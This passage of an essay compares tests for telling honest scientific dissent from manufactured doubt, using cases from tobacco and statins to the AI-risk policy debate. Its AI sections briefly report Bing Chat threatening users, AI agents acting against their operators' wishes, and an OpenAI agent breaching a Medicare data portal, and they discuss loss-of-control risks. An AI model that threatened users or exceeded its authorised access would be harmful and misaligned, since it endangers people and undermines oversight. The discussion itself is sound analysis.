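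Miller also looks for the best explanation of the dissent. He attributes Duesberg's dissent mainly to personal investment in his theory and to the political support he gained, though he says he has no space to give the evidence. This raises the difficulty about motives again, because Marshall was invested enough in his theory to drink a culture of bacteria, and his theory was correct.

### The cases compared

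The table shows whether each test would condemn the dissent in question, judged on what is known at the end of 2026.

| Dissent | Ignores criticism (Longino) | Bad faith with a financial stake (Oreskes) | Four conditions (Biddle and Leuschner) | Skewed and publicised (Le Bihan and Amadi) | Any of three conditions violated (Miller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette companies after 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
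| Fisher on smoking, 1958 | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ExxonMobil's executives after 1995 | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Energy Department report, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Coca-Cola's promotion of exercise research | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Marshall on ulcers, 1984 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Duesberg on HIV, late 1990s | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
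| Great Barrington Declaration, 2020 | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta on teenagers' mental health | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The tests in the table agree on the cigarette companies and on Marshall, but they conflict most sharply over Duesberg and Coca-Cola, and no single test clearly classifies both as obstructive. Duesberg was badly wrong, but tests based on industry interests don't apply to him because he had no commercial sponsor to protect. Coca-Cola had an obvious interest, but it can pass tests based on research quality because the research it promoted could be sound.

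The ExxonMobil row of the table shows a gap in the wording of the criteria. Two of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions and half of Le Bihan and Amadi's test are about dissenting research, but Rex Tillerson was contradicting research without doing any when he said in 2015 that climate models were not good enough. The table leaves out the sugar industry's 1967 review because it supported the majority view. Anyone who looks only for bad dissent will miss companies that help to build a misleading consensus.

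Dissenters in almost every row said the evidence was incomplete, and several pointed to a real anomaly. Marshall did both, so neither is a sign of obstruction. The cases differ much more in how well supported the finding was at the time and whether the dissenters tested their own alternative or only asked others for more proof.

### What observers could know at the time

Readers can apply some of these tests using only published material. A reader in 1965 could see that the cigarette companies had named no rival cause that met Cornfield's condition, and a reader in 2000 could see that Duesberg's list of drugs kept growing. Observers can also judge immediately who would suffer from a mistake, whether scientists could ever meet a critic's demand for evidence, and whether a claim went to the newspapers before it went to other researchers. It takes longer to judge whether somebody responds to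 criticism, because others have to publish the criticism first. Fisher, for example, had no published answer from Cornfield to respond to until 1959.

Proving bad faith usually requires documents, which tend to become public late. The public learned of Coca-Cola's part in its exercise network after about a year, of Meta's Project Mercury after about five, and of the Sugar Research Foundation's part in the Harvard review after almost fifty. De Melo-Martín makes the same point about tobacco, where the evidence of motive is overwhelming but came out long after the campaign had done most of its damage. Readers know about disclosed funding at once, but it shows only that a conflict of interest exists.

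### Answering, exposing and excluding

How reliable a test needs to be depends on what people do with the result. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 dissenting papers are obstructive and the other 950 are honest, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the obstructive papers and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 45 obstructive papers and 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of the flagged papers will be honest.

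If scientists only read the flagged papers more carefully, the test does little harm. If journals reject them, 95 honest papers go unpublished, and about five of those are correct if one honest dissenter in twenty is right. For 95 per cent of the flagged papers to be obstructive, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 honest paper in 400. Nothing in the philosophers' accounts suggests that any test is nearly that accurate.

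**Answering** dissent requires only evidence that it is wrong. Terzian and Corbalán, in *Our Epistemic Duties in Scenarios of Vaccine Mistrust*, argue that people generally have a duty to object to science denial, because silence may let others come to believe it. But answers take up scientists' time, can publicise the claim, and don't always work. De Melo-Martín cites a 2022 survey in which only about 57 per cent of American adults accepted that human activity plays a primary role in climate change, after decades of replies to the sceptics.

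Exposing a dissenter's funding requires records of who paid, how much and for what. The *BMJ* made four corrections to Gorski and Yamey's article because the records did not quite support its account. De Melo-Martín and Intemann had earlier argued, in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), that trying to discourage dissent for the sake of public policy is "both misguided and dangerous". They thought it misguided because the real problem is the mistaken belief that sound policy needs a scientific consensus, and dangerous because it could frighten honest critics into silence. They would prefer to make scientific institutions more deserving of trust. Furman agrees that trust mattered in South Africa, where Mbeki listened to Duesberg partly because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism.

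Leuschner replied in 2018 that fears of silencing honest critics are reasonable, but that people still have to expose manufactured dissent because otherwise nobody can identify it. Her reply is persuasive for dissent that somebody has secretly organised. A request for emails uncovered Coca-Cola's plan, which patient scrutiny of each exercise study would never have done. However, readers who learn who arranged an argument still need an answer to it.

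Excluding dissent requires the most evidence. *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent* (Nash, 2019) defends exclusion in some circumstances. The *South African Medical Journal* announced that it would no longer accept certain articles denying the accepted account of AIDS, and the *Los Angeles Times* stopped printing letters that said there was no evidence of human-caused climate change. Judge Kessler's 2006 order went further and permanently barred the cigarette companies from making false or misleading statements about cigarettes to the American public.

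Nash argues that public support for a policy depends partly on how probable people think the underlying claim is. Most people can't check the research, so they rely on what experts appear to believe. Dissent that distorts their impression of expert opinion can therefore change the policy, even if everyone understands that action doesn't require certainty. She also points out that tolerating bad dissent can silence people. Furman found, for example, that Mbeki's views on AIDS had suppressed disagreement within his own party.

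Nash suggests asking whether a view has already had a proper hearing, whether critics have answered it, what harm or good repeating it would do, and whether the speaker has any right to use that forum. AIDS denial had already had its hearing, and its supporters can still publish elsewhere if a journal rejects it. Kessler's order restricted speech in every forum, but it followed a long trial in which the companies could defend themselves. Twitter and YouTube had neither justification when they removed claims about masks in 2020 and 2021, before any large trials had settled how well masks protect the public.

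### The dispute over statins

Doctors widely prescribe statins to lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes. In *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies*, Martini and Andreoletti (2021) test six criteria of their own, based mostly on the social structure of science, on the dispute over these drugs. They cite articles from both sides. The cardiologist Steven Nissen called statin denial an "internet-driven cult", while Rita Redberg and Mitchell Katz wrote in a leading medical journal that the data on using statins to prevent a first heart attack were weak.

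These writers were partly discussing different patients. For people who already have heart disease, the benefit of statins is an established causal finding. In a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 such patients, published in 1994, about 12 per cent of those on a placebo died within roughly five years, compared with 8 per cent of those on a statin. For healthy people at low risk, the benefit is much smaller. A 2012 analysis of many trials estimated that a typical reduction in cholesterol would spare about 11 in every 1,000 of them a heart attack, a stroke or an operation to open an artery over five years. Two people who accept this estimate can reasonably disagree about whether the benefit is worth taking a daily pill.

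Tests based on money work badly in the statin dispute. Drug companies paid for most of the large trials, so a rule against conflicts of interest would count against the mainstream view. Under Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, discouraging statin use can't count as obstruction, however reckless it is, because it goes against the producers' interests. Le Bihan and Amadi's test works better. It would classify a website that told heart patients their statins were useless as obstruction, but not Redberg and Katz's argument, which they made to other doctors in a journal.

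Miller's condition on thresholds separates two complaints that critics often make together. Dismissing every trial that a drug company paid for rules out most of the evidence in advance, whereas researchers could meet a request to release their data on side effects.

Critics have also made mistakes and corrected them. In 2013 the *BMJ* published two articles that greatly overstated how often statins cause side effects. Rory Collins, an Oxford researcher who had helped to run major statin trials, objected, and the authors withdrew the figures. He wanted the journal to retract both articles, but an independent panel decided against it. The panel had good reason, since the argument about low-risk patients did not depend entirely on the mistaken figures.

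Many patients nevertheless reported muscle pain and other symptoms, and researchers investigated why in a British trial published in 2020. They recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects and gave them a statin in some months, a placebo in others and no tablets in the rest. The patients had worse symptoms when they took tablets, but the increase with the placebo was about 90 per cent as large as the increase with the statin. The researchers answered much of the complaint about side effects without having to establish who was paying the critics or why they had complained.

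## Advanced AI: the comparison used against those who play down the risks

Some researchers think future AI systems could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. Others think these fears are exaggerated, or too speculative to base laws on. Since about 2018, several writers who are worried about these risks have compared the doubters, or the companies that benefit from doubt, to the tobacco industry.

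### From a warning to an accusation

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked in 2018 whether anyone might exploit doubts about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) for political ends. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as preventing regulation. He found little politicised scepticism. Sceptics weren't buying advertisements, and they rarely attacked the people they disagreed with. Of 45 projects to build AI that could reason across many subjects, only two dismissed the risks.

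Baum did notice some hints of politics. AI researchers had lost funding in the 1970s and 1980s after grand predictions failed, so they had a reason to play down new ones. Executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to present software as harmless. Baum thought companies might promote doubts about the risks more heavily if regulation threatened their profits.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, was much blunter. He likened "AI risk denial" to climate denial and defined it as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. His main evidence for that consensus was a set of open letters with thousands of signatures. As with the Great Barrington Declaration, people chose whether to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of consensus. He also discounted most AI researchers because they don't specialise in safety. But people tend to go into AI safety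 when they are already worried, so agreement among specialists is easy to find, and Miller's test requires agreement among people of different backgrounds. Yampolskiy himself quotes a 2009 panel of AI experts who were sceptical overall about a large-scale loss of control.

Yampolskiy called it pure denialism to reject the risks of AI systems already in use, but he thought "skepticism" was a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligent systems, because they don't exist and nobody can test them. People who have since accused others of denialism often leave out this concession.

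In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding with the tobacco industry's, rather than comparing arguments. They asked readers to imagine a huge health policy conference in 2019 that tobacco companies had largely paid for, with many speakers on the companies' payroll. This alluded to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) summarises their further argument that technology companies support work on AI ethics to appear responsible while avoiding legislation, and look for academics who will help them fight it.

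*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty, and 97 per cent of those in ethics, had at some time taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. These figures show how much the field depends on industry, but they reveal very little about any individual, because a tie that nearly everybody has can't be used to tell the companies' defenders from their critics.

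### The case against waiting

The most careful version of the comparison comes from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based AI policy", which became common during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Their argument has five steps:

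1. The existing evidence about AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure.
2. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some risks.
3. Some rules restrict what developers may do with their systems (substantive regulation). Others govern how they work, for instance by making them document and report it (process regulation).
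4. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence.
5. People who demand strong evidence before allowing even process regulation therefore make that evidence harder to get, and industries have used such demands before to delay action.

One of their examples for the first step is Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, they write, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Another example is social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group openly, but subtler prejudices in its choice of words remain after training and are harder to measure. They add that a good record can be falsely reassuring, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful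 missions before it exploded on its tenth.

A critic could object that evidence can also be biased in the other direction, since a laboratory demonstration of an AI system behaving alarmingly gets more attention than a test in which nothing happens. This doesn't weaken the fourth step, because better reporting would correct both kinds of error.

The evidential threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), shows why the two kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a hazard, if real, would do 50 units of harm. A reporting rule would do 1 unit of harm if the hazard isn't real. If it is real, the rule gives an even chance of catching it in time, so going without the rule would add 25 units of harm on average. A ban would prevent all 50 units if the hazard is real, but would do 100 units of harm if it isn't.

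| Rule | Loss if unnecessary (*F*) | Loss from going without it (*M*) | Probability of harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 | 25 | 4% |
| Ban | 100 | 50 | 67% |

Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the hazard is real should support the reporting rule and oppose the ban, and doing both is neither inconsistent nor evasive.

The argument is weakest in treating its proposals as a light burden. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They say the downside of a badly drafted registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. But another measure would let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', and that comparison could decide expensive lawsuits. They answer that new laws or liability would follow only if people found the information persuasive,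 and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

The first four steps would be just as sound if every sceptic were honest. Only the historical part of the fifth step concerns motives, and the comparison with tobacco also appears there.

### Three quotations

Casper and colleagues present three quotations with the subject matter removed and ask readers to guess who said them. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, writing against SB 1047 in 2024, doubted that the risks justified a precaution, because "current evidence suggests otherwise". Fred Singer, arguing against climate action in 1990, thought the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

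Honest people also say these things, though the resemblance is striking. Suppose that 1,000 people oppose an AI law, of whom 100 are obstructing it and 900 are honest sceptics, and that 90 per cent of the obstructors and 80 per cent of the sceptics ask for more evidence. The other rates in this table are also invented, to show what stronger evidence would look like.

| Behaviour | Obstructors | Honest sceptics | Chance that someone who does this is an obstructor |
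|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more evidence | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| Won't say what evidence would be enough | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Hides unfavourable results of their own | 40 | 9 | 82% |

An observer would have put the chance at 10 per cent before hearing anybody speak, and would put it at 11 per cent after hearing the request for evidence. Ten such phrases, each as informative as the first and independent of the others, would raise it only to about 27 per cent. In practice the phrases wouldn't be independent, because a person who asks for more evidence is also likely to warn about haste and unintended consequences.

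People who use the same phrase can also recommend different policies. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. A group of academics who asked for research on marginal risk went on to recommend that governments make AI companies disclose more.

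The quiz removes the subject matter, which readers need to judge the speakers. The doctor testified a year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Singer wrote five years before the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect on global temperature, so his doubts were easier to defend then than later. Lofgren was discussing disasters that hadn't happened. The quiz does show that a reasonable tone doesn't guarantee good faith. A few pages earlier, Casper and colleagues themselves warn readers not to jump to conclusions from quotations out of context.

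They close with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green knew the tactic from working in the industry, but "always" is too strong. Drug regulators demand proof that a medicine is safe before anyone can sell it, and that demand delays the company.

### The charge of hidden affiliations

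Casper and colleagues' most specific accusation concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement that 17 academics published five days before Newsom's veto. The statement listed only their universities and research institutes, but five of the academics also had ties to companies that AI laws might affect. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

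The complaint is justified, because the statement was political and a legislator reading it could not have known that a Meta executive had signed it. But Casper and colleagues also call the ties "conveniently hidden", which implies intent, and they offer no evidence of intent. Pineau's job was public knowledge, and academics often list only their university. Casper and colleagues also thank two of the 17, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions, so relations can't have been very hostile.

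The disputed sentence in the statement is also narrower than the accusation suggests. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a "high evidentiary standard" only where governments pursue "highly committal policy". They wanted more transparency from developers and suggested a registry of capable models might help. But they said many details of transparency rules needed more study first, and their four milestones were vague. The first was a taxonomy of risks, and Casper and colleagues point out that one already existed.

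An enlarged group of 20 published a revised version in July 2025. They dropped the request for a high evidentiary standard and warned that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, citing the tobacco industry and the oil industry's 1980 booklet. They recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers who test their models. They also disclosed that at least eight of the 20 had ties to companies. The two sides were then close to agreeing on what governments should do first. A group that wanted only delay would have had little reason to recommend the rules its critics were asking for.

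Bommasani had by then also helped to write a report that Newsom requested in the month of the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used the examples of the tobacco and oil industries to argue for transparency and independent checks. They added that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies shared those industries' motives. They also rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, because people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

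They are less careful with the history. They call the oil companies' internal evidence "conclusive", although it consisted largely of forecasts that nobody could yet check. They also credit ExxonMobil's researchers with "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the shares of projections that later proved consistent with observations.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which is narrower than SB 1047 would have been and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In California, the call for more evidence preceded a year's delay and a weaker law, but it did not prevent regulation, and SB 53 is mostly the kind of law Casper and colleagues favour.

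### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a deeper objection to acting on forecasts. They argue in *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task) isn't meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. This is a serious point about numbers such as "10 per cent", which can look much more precise than they are. But the objection, if correct, also rules out claiming that the risk is small.

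Under Miller's standard, sceptics must ask for evidence that researchers could in principle obtain. Someone who dismissed every forecast and accepted only past catastrophes as evidence would fail, because nothing could persuade them until a catastrophe had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this in a later essay, published in 2025. They treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right and support monitoring how people use AI and what goes wrong. They also want society to become more resilient, with defences that would help whether or not AI turns out to be exceptionally dangerous.

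Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose drastic measures, such as restricting who may build powerful models, because they think these would make society less safe if AI develops as earlier technologies did. Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, described AI in June 2026 as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, they argue only against safety laws they consider overly aggressive, such as SB 1047, not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Cigarette companies, by contrast, resisted strong health warnings on their packs and lobbied for a single mild line instead, according to the California report.

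### Is there a finding to deny?

Anyone who accuses others of manufacturing doubt has to name a finding that was well supported when somebody disputed it, and "AI risk" covers many claims with very different evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, a research review by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the field's closest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments. According to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, the 2025 edition found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, biased or unreliable output, and violations of privacy. It found growing but incomplete evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control.

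| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| People use AI for scams and fake sexual images | Victims and recorded cases |
| AI systems can treat groups of people unfairly | Tests of systems and studies of their use |
| AI could help a novice make a biological weapon | Tests of models' knowledge and of the help they give |
| AI agents sometimes act against their operators' wishes | Laboratory experiments and some incidents |
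| AI could cause human extinction | Theoretical arguments and forecasts |

The tobacco comparison fits best near the top of the table. Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser whom Casper and colleagues quote, dismissed rules against AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist", although researchers had repeatedly documented such bias. But he said only that there hadn't been "massive" evidence, so he may have been disputing how common the harm was. Even so, his statement is closer to denying an established finding than any doubt about extinction is.

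Evidence in the middle rows has changed quickly. Lofgren and her colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties or create dangerous weapons, which was defensible at the time. By June 2025, according to the California report, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Anyone who repeated the 2024 claim unchanged would be ignoring this new evidence, although it doesn't show that anyone has built a weapon with AI's help.

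The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely this was. Such a review can include only what researchers and companies have made public, and it dates quickly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported that November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The incident is evidence that agents can do unauthorised damage, but not that they could permanently escape human control.

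The claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction is not a causal finding in the way that the harm from smoking is. Nobody can compare outcomes on planets with and without superintelligence. People who take the risk seriously rely on arguments about how such a system would behave, on experiments with weaker systems, and on expert opinion.

Surveys measure that opinion only roughly. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 15 per cent of those contacted took part, and researchers worried about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Wording mattered even more on other questions. Respondents gave even odds that machines could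 outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116.

In 2025, Severin Field published a smaller survey of the attitudes of 111 AI experts. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that power and resources would be useful to an AI system with almost any goal. Many were therefore judging the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it. Being an expert in building AI also doesn't make someone an expert in predicting its effects. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave about 0.4 per cent, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

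Most of the experts in these surveys think the risk deserves attention but disagree about its size, whereas almost all climate experts agree about the cause of the warming. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.4 per cent is well within the range of informed opinion on AI, and calling that person a denier misstates what the experts think. But 0.4 per cent of eight billion people is 32 million, so a precaution that actually reduced the risk could be worth considerable expense even on the sceptic's estimate.

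### What only the companies know

The cigarette and oil companies had research that contradicted what they told the public. AI companies also know more about their products than outsiders do, and according to the California report, they have the fullest information about their models' abilities and risks. But the comparison would hold only if they were hiding evidence that undermines their public statements.

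A recent case shows how hard this can be to judge. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

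Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a method for faster progress would be useful to rivals and might make the whole field more dangerous. It is also convenient, because any company would like to keep such a method from its rivals, and readers can't check which consideration mattered more. METR had separately concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. That is more worrying than the redactions, though a company can understate something because it is cautious or its information is out of date.

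Unlike in Meta's handling of Project Mercury, outsiders saw the data and published an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic also didn't deny the trend. Five days later it announced that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. To check whether observed progress had already reached the threshold, outsiders would need the redacted evidence. A government agency could read it in confidence, which would address Anthropic's worry about competitors and still let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator check the claim.

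Some evidence of what AI companies knew may never exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in emails, because a lawyer for injured customers could later show the emails to a jury. Honest and dishonest companies that take this advice will both leave little written evidence. If a future lawsuit turned up no AI equivalent of the tobacco memos, that would be only weak evidence that the company knew of no danger. Requiring developers to write down their risk assessments would make both guilt and innocence easier to establish.

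AI companies' public statements also fit the tobacco pattern poorly. Hiscott points out that some leaders of these companies emphasise the risks of their own technology, and Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses them of exaggerating the danger rather than denying it.

### What companies say to governments

In 2018, Baum found no large spending on politicised doubt. AI companies and investors have since become major political donors. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that a new political fund has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies the industry likes. They sorted the ways companies can influence regulation into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and counted 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

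The count depends heavily on judgement and on the choice of articles. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3 per cent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes regulation.

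The most common argument Birhane and colleagues found was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 per cent. Next came appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. All of these concern the drawbacks of regulation. A company can make them while accepting every finding about harm, whereas the cigarette companies' main argument for decades was that nobody had proved the harm. Birhane and colleagues also include playing down risks among their mechanisms, so the industry does some of both. But much of what they describe is ordinary lobbying, and calling it manufactured doubt would confuse two different complaints.

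American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. The researchers used language models to extract the sources cited in each comment, then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length.

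| Commenter | Compared with businesses | Sources in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but 64 per cent of the in-house research they cited had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

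Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments of businesses overwhelming regulators with technical information nobody else can match, which is one theory of how industries capture regulators. They think the shortage of evidence from businesses "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and suggest that those calls may be a delaying tactic.

The first half of that is a fair criticism of any company that demands evidence from others and supplies little itself. The second half needs more support. The 709 business comments came from many kinds of firms, and the study doesn't show that the firms demanding evidence were the ones that cited little. A company might also describe its own experience without citing anything, and a comment can cite many poor sources. Researchers could test the suspicion by identifying the businesses that asked regulators to wait for more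 evidence, then checking whether they had offered any or had opposed rules that would have made them disclose it.

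## Advanced AI: the comparison used against those who warn of the risks

AI companies also face the opposite accusation, that they manufacture alarm. Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who run these companies, and many critics doubt that they only want to inform the public. Like the charge of manufactured doubt, this one requires separate proof that a warning went further than the evidence and that whoever gave it had another purpose.

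Critics have suggested three main purposes, and each would leave different traces.

| Supposed purpose | How it would work | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Software that might end the world sounds powerful enough to buy or invest in | Sales or investment plans that use the warnings |
| Distraction | Legislators who discuss extinction have less time for bias, deepfakes and copyright | Less attention to present harms after the warnings, and plans to bring this about |
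| Capture | Frightened governments pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow | Company proposals that burden small rivals most |

Distraction and capture are hard to reconcile as aims, because a company would distract legislators in the hope of fewer rules but capture them in the hope of more.

### Three critics

Kayser-Bril, who works for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, mainly alleges that the warnings are a distraction. In March 2023 some technology executives, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of a second open letter, about extinction, and praised the voluntary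 rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril also briefly makes the capture argument, that companies could present themselves as the only ones able to control what they had made.

The suspicion is reasonable in Musk's case, since he founded his own AI company the same year. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic hadn't signed the first letter, so they broke no promise by carrying on. Kayser-Bril attributes the second letter to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although a non-profit organisation published it and many academics signed it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave politicians another reason to start thinking about more powerful systems. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 anyway, with rules against several present harms.

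Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract the public, in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about extinction made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the warnings don't distract the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time for hearings even if they worry about both kinds of harm.

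In *The AI distraction playbook*, the British policy writer Mulgan (2026) lists seven moves that he thinks have helped the industry avoid regulation. One of them, "amplify", is the charge of distraction. He traces it to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where researchers and executives signed a letter about making AI safe and, he writes, did not act on it. But Musk agreed to give $10 million to AI safety work after the conference. That money paid for no regulation, so Mulgan's complaint about the lack of rules still holds. Another move, "feint", is the separate charge that leaders call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private. His examples are ideas such as a universal basic income, which executives can safely support because no government is about to adopt it.

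In *Dear AI Companies*, a June 2026 essay, the computer scientist Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop building and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

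Newport was less sure of the motive in a television interview that month, PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026). He listed advertising, recruitment and capture as possible explanations, but thought it more likely that people in Silicon Valley had simply got used to talking this way. He doubted there was a grand plan, because the warnings had turned the public against a technology it might have liked.

His dilemma also leaves out a third possibility. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if the company closes, but an 8 per cent chance if it stays open and persuades its rivals to be more careful. Staying open would then be consistent with the warning. If the company's presence speeds up the race and raises the chance to 12 per cent, it ought to close. Outsiders can't measure these probabilities, and the person estimating them may become very rich by keeping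 the company open. Newport replies that nobody is entitled to sell a dangerous product just because a competitor abroad would. This is a strong moral objection to the companies' conduct, but it doesn't show that they disbelieve their own warnings.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, called all three versions "clearly false". He argued that experts without company ties are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

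For the first, Alexander cites the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. He writes that over half of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar disaster. The share depends on the question, and Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, puts it at about a third using another chart from the same survey. On either figure, the concern extends well beyond company executives.

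Alexander also names individuals. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, warn of catastrophe. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it, which suggests that he believes what he says.

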